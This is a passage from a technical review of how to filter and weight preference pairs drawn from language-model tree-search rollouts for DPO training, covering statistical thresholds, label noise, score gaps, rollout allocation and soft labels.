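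*PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) reports significant savings from the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance. The bound helps in longer races, but its usual form adds a term of $3\ln(3/\eta)/n$. For eight rollouts at 95% confidence, that term is about 1.5, which is wider than the whole scale.

**A posterior probability** gives the builder the most direct measure of how likely F is to be better than G, given these results. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, a step with $s$ successes in $n$ rollouts has a rate distributed as Beta$(s+1,\,n-s+1)$. That gives Beta(10, 4) for F and Beta(2, 4) for G, and F's rate is higher with probability 0.953.

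This rule suits a training set better than a guarantee against any error, which would take an impractical amount of search for 100,000 pairs. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) uses posterior probabilities to bound the expected number of false statements. If every kept pair has a probability of at least 0.95, at most 5% of the labels should be wrong on average. The posterior also remains valid when the results determine when sampling stops, which is useful in a search where visit counts depend on earlier results. Other methods need a new analysis for each way of allocating trials. For example, *Play-the-Winner Sampling for Selecting the Better of Two Binomial Populations* (Sobel and Weiss, 1969) analyzes a rule in which earlier results determine the next trial.

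This holds only if the model is right, and the flat prior is usually wrong for siblings. It implies that the rates of two steps differ by a third on average. For X and Y, which differ by 0.1, requiring a probability of 0.95 keeps 10% of the pairs, and 15% of those are in the wrong order. Among five equal siblings, the pair of best and worst passes this threshold in 39% of contexts. The table's second prior, Beta(5, 5), puts most rates within about 0.15 of one half and is enough to exclude F over G. A builder can fit the prior to steps from many trees, ideally accounting for how siblings tend to resemble each other.

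Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a verifier to predict a separate Beta distribution for each step. It learns from the number of successes in 16 rollouts, so it can draw on similar steps elsewhere. When choosing among 16 solutions, it beat a verifier trained on plain success ratios by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. The method also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps, so the gain can't be attributed to the training loss alone. Li and colleagues stop sampling only when the leading candidate's lower bound exceeds every rival's upper bound. A pair filter could use the same rule.

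### What stricter filtering costs

The rules differ mainly in how many real differences they discard to avoid keeping false ones. The next table shows the results of fixed thresholds at eight rollouts per step and adds a pair with a wide true gap, 0.8 against 0.4.

| Threshold | Equal steps kept | 0.6 against 0.5, kept | Order errors among those | 0.8 against 0.4, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties removed only | 80% | 82% | 31% | 95% |
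| 0.25 | 45% | 49% | 25% | 84% |
| 0.375 | 21% | 24% | 20% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 10% | 15% | 45% |
| 0.625 | 2% | 3% | 11% | 24% |

A threshold of 0.375 removes a third of the pairs with a true gap of 0.4. A threshold of 0.625 removes three quarters of them, and one in nine of the remaining X and Y pairs still has an order error.

The share of kept pairs with no real difference depends on how often siblings truly differ. Suppose both siblings have a true value of 0.5 in four out of five pairs, and the true values are 0.8 and 0.4 in the rest. With a threshold of 0.375 and eight rollouts per step, 56% of the kept pairs contain no real difference. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowers that to 41%. Keeping the threshold at 0.375 but running 32 rollouts per step lowers it to about 2% and still retains about 64% of the real differences. But a fixed total number of rollouts then covers only a quarter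 as many contexts.

Differences between options can matter even when they are too small to detect within the search budget. For example, a policy that gets each step of a five-step task right 90% of the time succeeds 59% of the time overall. If it could choose an option that works 95% of the time at every step, its overall success rate would rise to 77%. But if the policy's later steps stay the same, each better option raises the true success rate by only 0.03 to 0.05. With eight rollouts per option, a filter set at 0.375 would keep about 20% of such pairs at the first step, and nearly 40% of those would be in the wrong order. At the last step, where both options usually succeed, it would keep only about 3%. A builder who needs these improvements has to run far more rollouts on fewer contexts or find another source of information.

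### Errors that pass every rule

Visit counts measure how often the search tried the continuations it had found, but give no information about those it never sampled. Every rule here would have discarded the earlier pair of D and E after six visits each, before the search found D's good next step.

After 60 visits each, the gap was 0.42, or about five standard errors. This exceeds the Hoeffding requirement of 0.25, or 0.32 after correcting for ten comparisons, and the posterior probability is almost one. If E has an equally good continuation that the search missed, the two steps are equally good, but the pair still passes every rule. Counting the three next steps sampled under each sibling, instead of the 60 visits, would better reflect the evidence, but it would raise the Hoeffding requirement above 1, so no pair could pass.

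Rollouts that share later steps cause a milder version of the problem, and a rule can account for it if the builder can estimate the correlation between rollouts. If sharing doubles the variance of both scores, the gap between F and G falls from 2.0 standard errors to 1.4. This adjustment does not correct a scoring program that consistently scores the wrong result higher.

Guarantees for whole trees exist, but they require conditions that language-model searches do not meet. *Quantum Monte Carlo Tree Search with Fixed Confidence* (2026) includes a classical algorithm that divides the permitted error among all the leaves of a tree and all the rounds of sampling. With 25 leaves and a permitted error of 5%, the algorithm needs 61 observations at every leaf before it can drop a branch that trails by more than 0.5, and 288 at each remaining leaf before it can act on a gap of 0.25. It also starts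 from a finite tree with every leaf already listed, whereas a language model's tree contains only the continuations the policy sampled.

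## What filtering does to the trained model

A stricter threshold leaves fewer pairs in the wrong order in the training set, at least when rollouts are independent. This does not guarantee that a model trained on the remaining pairs will score higher on benchmarks or rank new options more reliably, especially options of similar quality. A filter can provide one of these three benefits without the others. Most experiments measure only benchmark scores, and most of them filter on scores that did not come from a search.

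### Verifiers trained at several thresholds

The most direct test comes from He and colleagues, whose Tree-PLV system scores each step with eight rollouts. They trained verifiers on pairs filtered at several thresholds and used each verifier to pick answers to GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose with the threshold but fell when the threshold reached 0.5. The trend was the same on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The paper shows the accuracies only in graphs, and its text describes only the trend.

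He and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of comparisons between similar solutions. Worse labels are unlikely to explain it, because raising the threshold from 0.375 to 0.5 should lower the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order. But the higher threshold also removes many correctly ranked pairs, including about a third of the pairs with true success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 that passed at 0.375. The verifier may have done worse because it had fewer pairs, or because fewer of them were hard to tell apart. The test can't show which explanation is right, because the number of pairs changes with the threshold. The paper reports the number of pairs only for 0.375.

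The cause of the rise is also uncertain. He and colleagues attribute it partly to less noise, but they did not measure how many labels were wrong at any threshold, and a higher threshold also increases contrast.

The MATH500 result is weaker support than a separate replication would be. Tree-PLV's preference pairs for mathematics come only from GSM8K, so the MATH500 test probably used the same verifiers on harder problems, and all the verifiers were fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. At Tree-PLV's best reported accuracies with Mistral-7B solutions, the standard error is about 1 percentage point on the 1,319 GSM8K problems and 2 points on MATH500. He and colleagues did not train a policy on these pairs, so the best threshold for DPO could be different.

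### Contrast when the labels are right

If a program can check every answer exactly, almost no labels are wrong, so an experiment can measure the effect of contrast alone. *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) did this with 48,000 writing prompts, each with four, five or six constraints that code can check, such as a maximum word length. A response's score is the share of constraints it meets.

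Kim and colleagues built pairs either by sampling 64 independent responses to each prompt or by running a Monte Carlo tree search with four continuations per node and four rollouts from each. The search produces pairs of complete responses that share a beginning and then diverge. It also used the model's evaluation of its own partial responses, but Kim and colleagues selected pairs by the code's scores alone. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark with different checkable constraints.

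The table shows the percentage of IFEval responses that met every constraint. The untrained model scored 71.71%. In the "equal sets" columns, the training sets had the same size and number of prompts at every level of contrast. In the "matched methods" columns, the training sets from independent sampling and tree search had the same size and number of prompts.

| Constraints met by chosen and rejected | Independent, equal sets | Tree search, equal sets | Independent, matched methods | Tree search, matched methods |
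|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1, of 4 | 79.24 | 79.48 | 79.24 | 79.48 |
| 4 and 2, of 4 | 77.44 | 77.76 | 78.86 | 79.68 |
| 4 and 3, of 4 | 74.09 | 75.65 | 76.74 | 79.59 |
| 5 and 2, of 5 | 76.32 | 76.59 | 76.32 | 76.59 |
| 5 and 3, of 5 | 74.13 | 76.14 | 76.25 | 76.47 |
| 5 and 4, of 5 | 72.40 | 74.06 | 74.18 | 75.15 |

With sets of equal size, scores were 2.5 to 5.2 points lower when the responses in each pair differed by one constraint instead of three, although training on any of the sets still improved on the untrained model. Code had checked the labels, so pairs ranked in the wrong order can't explain the drop. A filter can therefore raise benchmark scores by increasing the contrast within pairs, even if it removes no wrong labels.

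In the matched comparison, however, tree-search pairs that differed by one constraint out of four trained the model as well as pairs that differed by three. A model trained on the same kind of pair scored 75.65 with equal sets, so the two training sets must have differed, most likely in size. Tree search produces many low-contrast pairs. If size is the reason, more pairs can make up for low contrast, and a filter that discards most of the data to increase contrast may help little.

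Low contrast also did less harm to tree-search pairs than to independent ones. In the matched comparison, tree search led by 2.85 points for a difference of one constraint out of four, but by 0.24 for a difference of three. This may be because independent responses differ in many ways unrelated to the constraints, while tree-search pairs share a beginning, which removes some of those differences. A threshold tuned on independent responses could therefore be too strict for tree-search pairs.

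Kim and colleagues also replaced some of the poor rejected responses with better ones, keeping the size of the training set fixed. Mixing in these closer pairs raised the IFEval score from 78.49 to 79.97 with four-constraint prompts, but lowered it from 78.88 to 78.47 with five-constraint prompts. They write in the abstract that a mixture often works best, but in the discussion they call the results too inconsistent for a definite conclusion.

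These tests measured the contrast between finished responses with known scores. None of them filtered on a search average, so they do not indicate what threshold would suit an average of eight rollouts.

### Gaps in scores from reward models and judges

Most research on score gaps uses complete responses rated by a reward model or a language model acting as a judge, and the errors in these ratings differ from those in rollout averages. A rollout average varies from one search to the next, and more rollouts reduce that variation. A judge run without randomness gives a response the same score every time, including any mistake. Averaging repeated ratings may not help either. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the average of five ratings gave benchmark results 1.9 points lower than training on a single deterministic rating.

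Whether a small gap can be trusted also depends on the scorer. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) argues that strong reward models can reliably rank responses of similar quality, while weaker ones can rank responses only when they clearly differ in quality. A small gap from a strong reward model may therefore be reliable, but a lead of one success in eight rollouts is weak evidence no matter which model ran them.

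*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why large gaps help. In its model, the true reward difference plus a random error determines each label. The errors flip some labels, which shrinks the best-fitting parameters towards zero. If the labels were entirely random, the best fit would be no preference at all. Selecting large gaps counteracts this shrinkage, partly because errors rarely reverse a large gap, and partly because the selection favours pairs whose error happened to support the label.

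An invented example shows how large these effects can be. If one kind of step is truly better than another by a reward of 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that it will be labelled "chosen" 73% of the time. If errors flip a fifth of the labels, that share falls to 64%, and the reward difference that best fits the labels is only 0.57. If a filter then keeps only pairs with wide score gaps, and 95% of the remaining labels favour the better kind, the best-fitting difference rises to 2.9, almost three times the true one.

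The filter therefore replaces an underestimate with an overestimate. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this inflation and say that training needs regularisation or early stopping to contain it. Their proof of shrinkage also assumes that the error is small compared with the true gap. For close pairs from a short search, the error is usually larger than the gap, so the proof does not cover the pairs that a margin filter is meant to remove.

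The idea was tested by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways. The table gives the model's win rates, as judged by GPT-4. The gaps come from an external reward model, and a wide gap here means that the response labelled as chosen in the dataset scored well above the other.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | General instructions |
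|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2,000 | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| 2,000 with the widest gaps | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| 2,000 with gaps near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| 2,000 where the reward model contradicts the label | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Whole dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Training on pairs with score gaps near zero gave worse results than training on randomly selected pairs on all three datasets. Training on pairs with wide gaps gave much better results than random selection on two of them. On the dialogue data it scored two points lower, a difference that could be chance with 400 test prompts. Training on the whole dialogue dataset gave better results than either wide-gap or random selection.

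Part of the benefit may not carry over to search trees. In these datasets, the labels and the reward model's scores come from different sources, so a wide gap means two sources agree. In a search pipeline, the score determines the label, so a margin filter can't remove pairs whose label a second source contradicts, which are the most harmful kind in this table.

Deng and colleagues' own method, BeeS, makes more use of such agreement. It combines the reward model's gap with the gap implicit in a small model trained by DPO. It turns each gap into a probability that the label is right, then combines the two as if the sources were independent:

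$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69, so a pair ranks low if either source gives it a low probability. With 2,000 pairs, BeeS scored 83.25 on summaries, 90.25 on dialogue and 91.68 on general instructions.

### When a wider gap stops helping

In *AIR*, training on pairs with the widest score gaps gave the worst results. He, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate responses from 0 to 9 and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs grouped by gap. Across six benchmarks, training on gaps of 2 or 3 gave an average score 1.29 points higher than training on gaps of 1, and 5.42 points higher than training on gaps of 4 or more. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the advantage was only 0.2 points over gaps of 1 but 11.8 points over gaps of 4 or more.

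They suggest that very wide gaps make the task too easy and lead to overfitting. Another possible cause is that their responses came from 17 models, so a wide gap may often have paired a strong model's response with a weak one's. A model in training can then learn to recognise which model wrote a response rather than how good it is. In a separate test, they always took the chosen response from the model in training and the rejected one from another model, which lowered the average on three benchmarks from 29.39 to 23.37. The reverse lowered it to 15.88. Sibling steps usually come from the same policy, so a wide gap between them should carry less of this risk.

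Tsai and colleagues found that the minimum gap made little difference to the trained model. With minimum gaps from 1 to 5 on their rubric scores, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.60% and 38.99%, with the best result at 3. Raising the minimum from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The effects of cleaner labels, less data and fewer training updates may have partly cancelled out. They also report that a high minimum gap shifts the data towards pairs whose chosen response came from a stronger "teacher" model. They did not train on unfiltered pairs, so the results do not show whether filtering helped.

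*Finding the Sweet Spot* also reports better results from wide but not extreme gaps. Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean reward with one two standard deviations below it usually worked best, ahead of pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. This is a reason to test sibling pairs less extreme than the best and worst. Small gaps did poorly, but no type of pair made the model worse than it was before DPO.

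The studies disagree about whether the quality of the chosen response matters apart from the gap. In *AIR*, chosen responses rated 8 or more gave results 9.35 points higher than those rated 6 or less when the mix of gaps was similar. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference between chosen responses that met three of four constraints and those that met all four when the difference within the pair was the same. Both results could be true, because Kim and colleagues compared good responses with perfect ones, while the lowest group in *AIR* included poor responses.

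Filtering by score gap also contributed little to *AIR*'s combined recipe, which used 14,000 pairs. Requiring moderate gaps raised the average on five benchmarks from 42.15 to 42.60, and then requiring highly rated responses raised it to 43.96.

### Studies in which small gaps helped

*AIR* also contains evidence for training on fine distinctions. He, Zhang and colleagues grouped instructions by how much the scores of five responses varied. Low-variance instructions gave the best results, with gains of 3.7 points on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on ArenaHard. They argue that such instructions force the model to learn subtle differences rather than obvious errors. In a search tree, the equivalent is a context where all siblings score alike, and a margin filter tends to discard every pair from it.

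Judge scores are an imperfect parallel to rollout averages, because a judge's small distinctions may be consistent, while small differences between rollout averages are often due to chance. *AIR*'s two findings are compatible, because low-variance instructions can still supply some pairs with a gap of 2. Together they suggest choosing contexts where all the options are competent, then requiring a moderate gap between the two options in each pair.

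Deng and colleagues tested a "Low-Gap" baseline of pairs whose two responses are highly similar by a text-based measure. In one of four settings, training on these pairs gave a win rate of 28.19%, compared with 26.28% for pairs with a wide reward gap and 22.74% for random pairs. The wide reward gap did better in the other three settings, though by only 0.15 points in one. Responses with similar wording can differ in quality, so the Low-Gap baseline's higher win rate in that one setting is evidence for training on pairs with similar text rather than pairs with close scores.

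*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap (2025)* selects pairs with a small gap in implicit reward, meaning the policy barely separates them. This selection worked better than a margin-based method for training both reward models and policies. But a small implicit gap shows that the policy has yet to learn the preference, and the external score gap for the same pair may be wide.

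Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found that the two kinds of gap often lead to contradictory assessments of the same data. Their measure favours pairs with a wide external gap that the policy has not yet matched. Selecting pairs this way gave better results than existing measures across several models and training losses. By this measure, a pair with a wide search gap is of little use if the policy already strongly prefers the chosen step.

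Selecting pairs that are difficult for the policy can also select mislabeled ones. A policy may rank a pair against its label because the distinction is hard to learn or because the label is wrong. When Deng and colleagues selected the pairs that a small DPO-trained model most strongly ranked against their labels, win rates were between 19.75% and 37.02%, far below those from random selection. The strategy therefore needs accurate labels, which a short search often can't provide.

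### What the filter leaves out

A filter can also harm training by removing comparisons that the model needs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyse this problem for models that learn a score from pairs. They show that for any cut-off $k$ above zero, the share of test pairs ranked correctly is, with high probability, at least

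$$\Pr(|\Delta| \ge k) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2\,\lambda}.$$

$\Delta$ is the true score difference in a test pair and $D$ is a constant. $C$ grows with model complexity and shrinks as the training set grows. $\lambda$ measures connectivity, meaning how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test.

Filtering reduces the number of training pairs, which raises $C$, and it may lower $\lambda$. It does not change the true differences among test options. Larger differences there would make ranking easier, because moderate errors in the learned scores would no longer change the order. The analysis assumes labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it covers only the harms of filtering and leaves out the benefit of removing order errors.

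Four siblings with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 form six pairs. A threshold of 0.375 keeps the four that match a high value with a low one. If the model learns a separate score for each step and all pairs count equally, connectivity falls by a quarter. If the values are 0.9, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2, the same threshold keeps only two pairs, 0.9 over 0.2 and 0.6 over 0.2. The sibling at 0.55 is then in no pair, so connectivity is zero. A language model can still infer something about that step from similar text elsewhere, so how much information is lost in practice depends on what the other trees contain.

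Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of larger true differences with 16 artificial items. They spaced the items' true scores evenly, which widened the smallest differences without changing the order. A small neural network then learned the order much more accurately from few comparisons, though the advantage shrank as comparisons were added. Accuracy improved most on the pairs that were originally closest. A margin filter can't reproduce this effect, because it removes close pairs instead of widening the differences within them.

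They then varied how difficult the rejected items were. Very easy and very hard rejected items both lowered connectivity. Low connectivity went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Increasing connectivity improved accuracy only when the true differences were large, so keeping close pairs for coverage is unlikely to help much if nearly all the pairs are close.

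Real data showed a similar trade-off. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on general instructions. The model trained on HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset, learned an average gap of 10.8 and ranked 74.0% of test pairs correctly. The model trained on SHP, a set of human preferences, learned a smaller gap of 8.8 but ranked 78.4% correctly, and SHP had more than four times the connectivity of HH-RLHF. The model trained on data from the same source as the test pairs was the most accurate, at 82.2%, with the widest gap and the second-highest connectivity. The datasets also differ in subject, so connectivity may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

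Filtering can also keep a larger share of pairs from some depths of the tree than from others. In an invented example, a task has five steps. At one step the policy can choose an option that works 95% of the time or one that works 65%, and each of the other steps works 80% of the time. If the choice comes at the last step, the true gap is 0.30. If it comes at the first step, the gap is only 0.12 because any of the four later steps may still fail. With eight rollouts per option and a threshold of 0.375, the filter keeps 47% of the last-step pairs and 24% of the first-step pairs. About 13% of the first-step pairs it keeps are in the wrong order, compared with almost none of the last-step pairs.

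The tilt can also go the other way, as in the earlier five-step example, where both options at the last step usually succeeded and few of those pairs passed. Low visit counts add another distortion, because the least reliable part of the tree can supply a large share of the training set. Deep in a tree, two siblings may have only one rollout each, and if both steps succeed half the time, half of those pairs pass any threshold.

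Filtering also changes the mix of tasks. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning (2026)* describes a filter based on whether individual actions were correct. It removed 57% of the candidate pairs for retail tasks, 26% for airline, 14% for telecom and 12% for banking. If each type of task had started with the same number of pairs, retail's share would have fallen from 25% to 15%. A margin filter can have the same effect when one type of task has many pairs with small true differences, or unusually noisy scores. Average performance over all tasks may then rise while performance on the type that lost the most pairs falls.

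### Whether the trained preferences are reliable

A model can score well on a benchmark and still rank steps badly. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of label sources, the verifier trained on rollout labels was the best at picking answers but the worst at finding errors in the hardest problems. Tree-PLV's accuracy is likewise limited evidence of how well it ranks steps, because a verifier can pick one good answer out of 64 without ordering the rest correctly.

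Training curves are not a reliable guide either. Deng and colleagues found that the loss fell about as fast on pairs whose labels the reward model contradicted as on pairs whose labels it strongly supported. The loss stayed higher on pairs with gaps near zero. A lower loss after filtering therefore shows that the remaining pairs are easy to learn, but their labels may still be wrong.

The gap in implicit reward, or implicit margin, can mislead in another way. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a correct chosen step by 1 and that of the rejected step by 5. The margin widens by 4 (before multiplying by $\beta$), but the policy is now 37% as likely to produce the correct step as before. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* tried 16 DPO configurations and concluded that an increase in the chosen step's likelihood was a better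 guide for selecting a model than the margin.

*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning (2026)* measures preferences more directly. It trains models on clean preference data and on versions with 20% or 40% mismatched data, then checks how often each model agrees with held-out clean pairs. One of the filters it tests removes the 5% or 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins. However, average agreement can hide harm to close pairs. For example, if 80% of the held-out pairs are easy, and a filter raises accuracy on them from 95% to 98% but lowers accuracy on the close pairs from 60% to 55%, overall accuracy rises from 88% to 89.4%.

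## What to do with close pairs instead of discarding them

More search can show whether the two steps in a close pair really differ in quality, but it takes a lot of compute. It takes less compute to keep the pair and change how training uses it, by softening the label, using the size of the gap, or imitating the chosen step without penalising the rejected one.

### The cost of settling a close pair

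Take two steps with true success rates near 0.5, and give each $n$ fresh rollouts. The standard error of their gap is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. Two equal steps produce a gap wider than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, which is the usual test of statistical significance. A measured gap of 0.1 reaches that level when

$$n = 0.5\times\left(\frac{1.96}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 192.$$

However, if the true gap is 0.1, the measured gap falls below 0.1 about half the time, so 192 rollouts per step would miss half of such pairs. To detect 80% of them, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off:

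$$n = 0.5\times\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 392.$$

| True gap | Rollouts per step for a measured gap of this size to be significant | Rollouts per step to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 192 | 392 |
| 0.05 | 768 | 1,570 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of rollouts needed. Bechhofer's procedure needed only 136 rollouts per step for a gap of 0.1 because it requires no minimum lead. Steps with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 need about half as many rollouts as steps with rates near 0.5.

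Settling one pair with a gap of 0.1 therefore takes about 784 rollouts, enough to score 49 pairs at eight rollouts per step. If rollouts share later steps and this doubles the variance, settling the pair takes twice as many rollouts. For a pair like D and E, the search would have to sample new next steps instead of repeating the known ones.

### Sending rollouts where they help

Ordinary tree search is poorly suited to resolving close pairs. Kaufmann and Koolen (2017), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification*, point out that collecting as many successes as possible can conflict with finding the best move quickly. They instead use best-arm identification, which tries to find the best of several options with few trials and a fixed chance of error.

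The method puts a confidence interval around the average score at each leaf and passes the intervals up the tree. When there is no opponent, a node's lower and upper limits are the highest lower limit and the highest upper limit among its children. At the root, the method compares the leading step with its strongest challenger, the other step with the highest upper limit. The next rollout goes to whichever has the wider interval. The search stops when the challenger's upper limit exceeds the leader's lower limit by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

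In the earlier example, step F succeeded in 9 of 12 rollouts and step G in 1 of 4. UCB1 with a constant of $\sqrt{2}$ would give the next rollout to F, because its score of 1.430 is slightly higher than G's 1.427. Best-arm identification would give it to G, which has the wider interval. At success rates near 0.5, one more rollout of G cuts the variance of the estimated gap by 15%, compared with 2% for one more rollout of F.

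The tolerance limits how much a wrong label can matter. If all the intervals contain the true values and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the leader may be the worse step, but by less than 0.05. With no tolerance, the number of rollouts needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. For two steps that differ by 0.1 and a permitted error of 5%, the main term in Kaufmann and Koolen's bound is about 5,900 rollouts in total. They recommend narrower intervals in practice, but even with those, separating scores of 0.6 and 0.5 takes about 1,000 rollouts per step. These figures exceed 392 partly because the method checks its results after every rollout, which creates more opportunities for a false result by chance.

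Testing whether a step's value reaches a fixed level can take less computation. *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for the root of a tree. A builder could apply the test to each sibling separately. If one sibling's value is above the level and the other's is below it, the first ranks higher.

Testing a single step takes at least about $\ln(1/\delta)/d$ rollouts, where $\delta$ is the permitted error and $d$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish the step's true rate from the level. The formula is exact only as $\delta$ approaches zero. With an error of 5% and a level of 0.5, it gives about 16 rollouts for a step with a true rate of 0.8 and about 150 for one at 0.6. Separating steps at 0.6 and 0.5 with a level of 0.55 would take about 590 rollouts for the step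 at 0.6 alone. The test therefore saves rollouts on steps that are clearly good or bad, but not on close pairs. It may never reach a decision on a step whose true rate equals the level.

Nameki and colleagues also improve the rule that divides rollouts among leaves. The older rule calculates each leaf's ideal share of all rollouts so far and samples the leaf furthest below its share. After a bad start, this can waste thousands of rollouts. In their example, 10,000 early samples go mostly to the wrong leaves, and the rule then brings one leaf to about 9,000 samples when 4,600 would be enough. Their rule avoids this by sampling the leaf with the highest ratio of ideal share to actual count. On random trees with 9 to 243 leaves, the number of rollouts it needed approached the theoretical minimum much faster than with the other methods, and it gave no wrong answers in 1,000 runs at each setting.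 However, they tested error rates of one in 100,000 and smaller, far stricter than training data needs, and the trees were artificial, with every leaf known in advance.

Recent reinforcement learning methods for agents also choose where to spend rollouts. *TRACE* (2026) first runs complete attempts at each task, then samples new continuations from chosen points within them. It uses one framework to divide the budget between new attempts and new branches. *Maximizing Rollout Informativeness under a Fixed Budget* (2026) chooses which branches to expand by how much each adds to those already chosen. It notes that a search run to answer a single question can have a budget orders of magnitude larger than one run for training.

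A theoretical result also supports searching each task less. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds a training error that depends on the number of prompts and the number of rollouts per prompt. If every rollout takes the same amount of compute, the bound is lowest with one rollout per prompt and as many prompts as possible. If reading a prompt also takes compute, the best number of rollouts per prompt depends on how that compares with the compute needed to generate a rollout. The result does not transfer directly to preference pairs, which need at least two rollouts from the same context, but it is a reason to doubt that 784 rollouts on one close pair are a good use of compute.

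### Softening the label

Standard DPO treats every label as certain. Xie and colleagues instead use a conservative version of the loss that gives some weight to the reverse order:

$$\ell = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta h) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\beta h), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{N_w/N_l + 1}.$$

Here $h = \log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)$ measures how far the policy has moved towards the chosen step and away from the rejected one, and $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the two steps' visit counts. For F over G, with 12 and 4 visits, $\alpha$ is $1/(3+1) = 0.25$, so the pull towards F at the start of training is half as strong as in standard DPO. It falls to zero when $\sigma(\beta h) = 0.75$, whereas standard DPO never stops separating the two steps.

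The formula uses only the ratio of the visit counts. Three visits against one give the same $\alpha$ as 300 against 100, although the larger search provides far more evidence. If the rejected step has more visits, $\alpha$ exceeds one half and training favours the rejected step. Equal visit counts give an $\alpha$ of one half, so training on the pair keeps the policy's original preference, however wide the score gap.

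The next table compares three ways to set $\alpha$. The "sigmoid" column uses $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$. The last column gives the probability that the label is wrong, calculated from the results with the flat prior used earlier.

| Visits, chosen and rejected | Successes | Visit-count $\alpha$ | Sigmoid $\alpha$ | Probability that the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 4 | 9 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
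| 3 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 300 and 100 | 200 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 | under 0.001 |
| 4 and 12 | 3 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 8 and 8 | 5 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Visit counts carry some information, because a search returns more often to steps that score well. But Xie and colleagues' search also favours steps that the policy already considers likely. If two steps have equal values but the policy gives one three times the probability of the other, the likelier step gets about three times the visits. If it also scores slightly higher by chance, the smoothed loss strengthens a preference that the policy already had. Their pair selection makes uneven counts common, because at each depth it multiplies each parent's visit count by the range of its children's counts and picks the parent with the highest result.

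Their main experiments do not test the smoothing separately, but they do show the value of better labels. Adding known solutions to the search raised the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%, and the trained model's score on MATH rose from 32.2% to 34.7%.

A theorem from Putta and colleagues gives a reason to soften labels even when a search has measured both values exactly. For two siblings, the best policy under the penalty for drifting from the reference policy satisfies

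$$\beta\log\rho(a_w) - \beta\log\rho(a_l) = Q(a_w) - Q(a_l).$$

Suppose a pair appears many times with labels drawn at random. The DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the left-hand side equals the share of labels that favour $a_w$. If each label favours $a_w$ with probability $\sigma(Q(a_w)-Q(a_l))$, these two conditions agree, and DPO recovers the best policy. Using that probability as $1-\alpha$ in the smoothed loss has the same effect on average as drawing labels.

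Agent Q's hard labels set the share to 1. No finite separation can match that, so only the end of training limits how far the policy moves. If values lie between 0 and 1 and aren't rescaled, the theorem's probability never exceeds 0.73, even when one action always succeeds and the other always fails.

A label of 0.73 can still change the policy a great deal, because $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better action over the worse one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A gap of 0.25 multiplies them by about 12. Dividing every gap by 5 before training would reduce these changes. Multiplying every gap by 5 would move the labels further from 0.5 and have the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by 5.

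The theorem assumes true values. If two steps are equally good and a gap of 0.25 is due to chance, the soft-label target is still a 12-fold increase in the odds of one over the other. But the initial gradient is only an eighth as large as with a hard label, so the mistake does less damage early in training.

### Training on the size of the gap

Some methods use the gap directly in training. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPPD*, subtract a multiple of it inside the DPO loss:

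$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h - \gamma\,(V_w - V_l)\big).$$

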